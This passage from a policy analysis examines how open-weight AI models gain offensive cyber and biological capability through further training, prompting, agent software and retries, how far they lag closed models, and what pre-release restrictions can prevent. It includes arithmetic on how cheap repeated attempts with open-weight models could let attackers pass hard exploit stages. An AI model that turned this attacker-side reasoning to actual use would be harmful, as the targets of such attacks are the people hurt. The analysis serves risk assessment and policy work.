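Better prompts draw out knowledge the model already has, as Esvelt's follow-up questions did with Claude Sonnet 3.5. Tools such as search engines let a model look up what it would otherwise get wrong. Agent software, which runs a model through a long task, can keep notes, check results and repeat a failed stage. More computation lets the model try more approaches. Further training changes the model's parameters, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can attempt it.

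Two open-weight models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, released about two months apart, show how much a model can gain from further training. Z.ai explains in *GLM-5.3*, its page for the newer model, that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every gain came from later training.

| Cyber test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (progress towards exploiting flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
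| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | 29 of 869 tasks | 105 of 869 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 of 869 tasks | 130 of 869 tasks |

Tripling the time limit let GLM-5.2 solve 10 more tasks on ExploitGym, while the further training that produced GLM-5.3 added 76 within the original limit. Z.ai describes the test conditions for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, so different conditions may account for part of the gain. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score of 24% is more reliable, because the previous best open-weight model also scored 24% in the joint British and American assessment that Woodward and Rogoyski summarise.

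Z.ai writes that as it increased this training, cyber capability developed faster than expected. A developer can apparently move a model far along the curve without planning to.

Further training may even have helped the model get past a hard step. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on 100 difficult tasks that required taking full control of a program. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, while GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Claude Mythos Preview 6%. Anthropic interprets this as the crossing of a threshold.

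The numbers are too small to be sure. If each model made one attempt per task, GLM-5.2 could have a true success rate of up to about 3% and still score zero. If the two GLM models were equally good, the newer one would still get all four successes about one time in sixteen. But the ExploitBench and ExploitGym results make it very likely that the newer model is better, and the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the improvement was a step or a steep but continuous rise.

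A small group of attackers might not be able to repeat what Z.ai did with its own staff, data and computers, but in this case they don't need to, because Z.ai published the improved parameters.

Closed models can also change between releases. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a range that no model had completed before, which AISI cites as evidence that a large gain doesn't always require a new model. AISI also thinks performance on its ranges would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens per attempt, especially for recent models. Its published scores for open-weight models are probably slight underestimates, because it did not try special methods to improve their performance.

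### Whether such gains can overcome a hard step

In the ten-stage example, improving the easier stages doesn't help much. If better prompts and software raised the older model's success at the other nine stages from 70% to 90%, while the hard stage stayed at 1%, completions would rise from 0.4 to about 4 per 1,000 attempts, compared with 349 for the newer model.

Retries could help a lot more. With 70 independent tries at the hard step, an attacker would have about an even chance of passing it, and completions with the older model would rise from 0.4 to 20 per 1,000. With the same number of tries, completions without a model would rise to only about 5 per 1,000. A step that looks nearly impossible in one try may therefore be passable if each try takes few resources and failures have no consequences.

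Some open-weight models are already very cheap to run. AISI estimates that a full attempt at one of its ranges costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.6. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, and retrying doesn't help at a stage where a model always fails for the same reason.

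The likely effect of elicitation depends on what makes a step hard. If a model loses track of a long plan, better agent software might fix this. If it lacks rare knowledge, a search tool or further training might supply it. If the obstacle is a person's inexperience in a laboratory, these methods can only improve the advice, and each retry may take weeks of work. Improvement after release is therefore more likely to get an old model past a hard step in a cyberattack than in a biological attack.

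### Smaller models

Smaller models matter because people can run them privately on ordinary equipment. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an August 2025 analysis showing that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year or less. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, is far too large for such a card, but its page lists 37 compressed versions, which store the parameters less precisely to save memory.

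A small model that nearly matches a larger one on separate questions can still do much worse on a long attack. In the example, lowering reliability at each stage from 90% to 88% would cut completions from 349 to 279 per 1,000, and lowering it to 80% would cut them to 107. Small models may also lack rare technical knowledge, as Gu and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies suggests. They could therefore take longer to become useful for the hardest goals than general test scores suggest.

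### How long a step would stay out of reach

If a closed model crosses a step, people who want to avoid its safeguards may have to wait for an open-weight model to cross it too. Raschka (2026) estimated this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so two estimates can differ just because researchers made them at different points in this cycle.

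The lag seems to be longer for cyber capability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that in October 2026 GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In mid-2026, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures don't show whether the gap has since widened.

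Public tests may understate how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared scores on 17 tests. Open-weight models were about four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. For a difficult attack that doesn't resemble any public test, the longer estimate may be more accurate.

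There is less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test that involved reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. That skill is a little closer to guiding someone through physical work than answering written questions is, though assembling furniture tolerates much more error than working with cells.

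Together, these estimates suggest that open-weight models would reach a step roughly three to ten months after a closed model did. Mythos Preview is the best test so far. In July 2026, AISI cautioned that the earlier lag did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump Mythos Preview had made in April. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities had arrived, five months after Mythos Preview was announced. In the results Vonk relays, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

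An average lag can still be a poor guide to a particular step. For example, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once but never achieved the most serious outcome on a separate test. A lag of a few months also means a larger capability gap when progress is fast. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of six to seven months means that closed models can handle tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long, or four to five times as long if it doubles every three months.

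If the cyber lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model should be able to solve AISI's Zero Energy range by about the middle of 2027. Better elicitation could bring that date forward. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the time between the first model with an ability and the first open-weight one may be longer than the gap between their release dates.

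### What precautions on a new open-weight model can protect

A developer loses control of an open-weight model on release, so the most important precautions come before then. The developer can delay publication, keep the model closed or limit access to selected users. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai initially offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments.

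How much these precautions achieve depends on what people can already download. Suppose the best model available without protection is 10 units behind a new one on the invented capability scale from the first section, and the new model's developer keeps it away from all attackers. The table shows how much of the uplift the new model could give would be prevented.

| Capability of the new model | True jump at 60 | Steep S-shape | Steady slope |
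|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | No uplift to prevent | 3.5 of 3.7 points | 2 of 11 points |
| 65 | 20 of 20 points | 12.5 of 16.3 points | 2 of 13 points |
| 75 | 0 of 20 points | 3.5 of 19.8 points | 2 of 15 points |
| 85 | 0 of 20 points | 0.2 of 20 points | 2 of 17 points |

On the slope, the precautions always prevent 2 points of uplift, because attackers can get the rest from the older model. With a true jump, they prevent all of the uplift when the new model is just above the jump, but none once an unprotected model has also passed it. On the S-shape, they prevent the most while the new model is on the steep part and the older one is still near the bottom.

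The dispute about Mythos Preview shows why the performance of older models matters. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June 2026 that the spread of capable open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos Preview irrelevant. That argument was reasonable for ordinary cyber tasks but premature for the hardest ones. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, scored zero on Anthropic's 100 difficult tasks. Until GLM-5.3 arrived later that summer, restricting Mythos Preview still kept most of the capability it added on such tasks from being openly available.

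The delay was useful because defenders used it to prepare. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of defenders, and Fasano and colleagues report that this group found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had access to comparable models. A delay of a few months is much less useful if defenders have no way to prepare.

GLM-5.3's release then provided some evidence about what happens when an open-weight model crosses an apparent threshold. About a month later, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public sign of change and wrote that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview would have looked more like an acceleration than a step change in risk. He reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". He largely stood by his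 view but was less sure that "fine" described what was coming. He also noted that finding a way to exploit a flaw is only one stage of an attack.

A month or two is too short to judge the effect of a model that people can keep using for years, and defenders had already had time to fix some of the flaws. But Lambert's observation is evidence against the idea that crossing a threshold at one stage must quickly cause a disaster.

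### When small increments add up

Judging each model only against the last one can miss a large risk that builds up through many small increases, as in the first section's example of five models that each added one point.

Comparing success rates as ratios can hide the problem even more. Suppose six successive open-weight models raise the chance of passing each of ten stages from 60% to 90%, in steps of five percentage points.

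| Release | Completions per 1,000 attempts | Ratio to the previous level | Completions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | | |
| First | 13 | 2.2 | 7 |
| Second | 28 | 2.1 | 15 |
| Third | 56 | 2.0 | 28 |
| Fourth | 107 | 1.9 | 51 |
| Fifth | 197 | 1.8 | 90 |
| Sixth | 349 | 1.8 | 152 |

Together, the releases multiply the success rate by 58, although none of them much more than doubles it. A developer that looked only at the ratio between successive success rates would find each release slightly less worrying than the one before, even though each adds more completed attacks.

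The comparison with existing models still correctly describes what a developer's decision would change, because withholding a new model can't undo earlier releases. If the sixth model stays private, attackers can still use the fifth and complete 197 attempts in 1,000. Blaming the sixth model's developer for all 343 extra completions would exaggerate what it could have prevented.

The reply works for a single decision when other developers' plans are fixed, but less well when developers respond to each other. Suppose two companies have equally capable models ready to publish in the same week. Each can argue that its release adds nothing because the other will publish anyway, so both publish. If one company's waiting would make the other more likely to wait, the comparison underestimates how much harm withholding a model prevents. An early release may also give competitors a reason to publish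 sooner.

Comparing a new model with existing ones shows how much risk its release would add. Comparing it with a fixed baseline, such as the 2023 AI that Anthropic uses for its novel-weapons threshold, shows how much risk has built up and how strong society's other defences need to be. A government could cap total uplift over a fixed baseline and use the comparison with existing models to decide which restrictions would reduce that uplift most.

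If uplift rises in a true step, one release accounts for nearly all of it, so it can't build up unnoticed through small increments. Comparing that release with the previous model should reveal the change if the tests include the hard step. The first developer to publish an open-weight model above the step then adds nearly all the uplift, and every later developer can truthfully say that its model adds very little.
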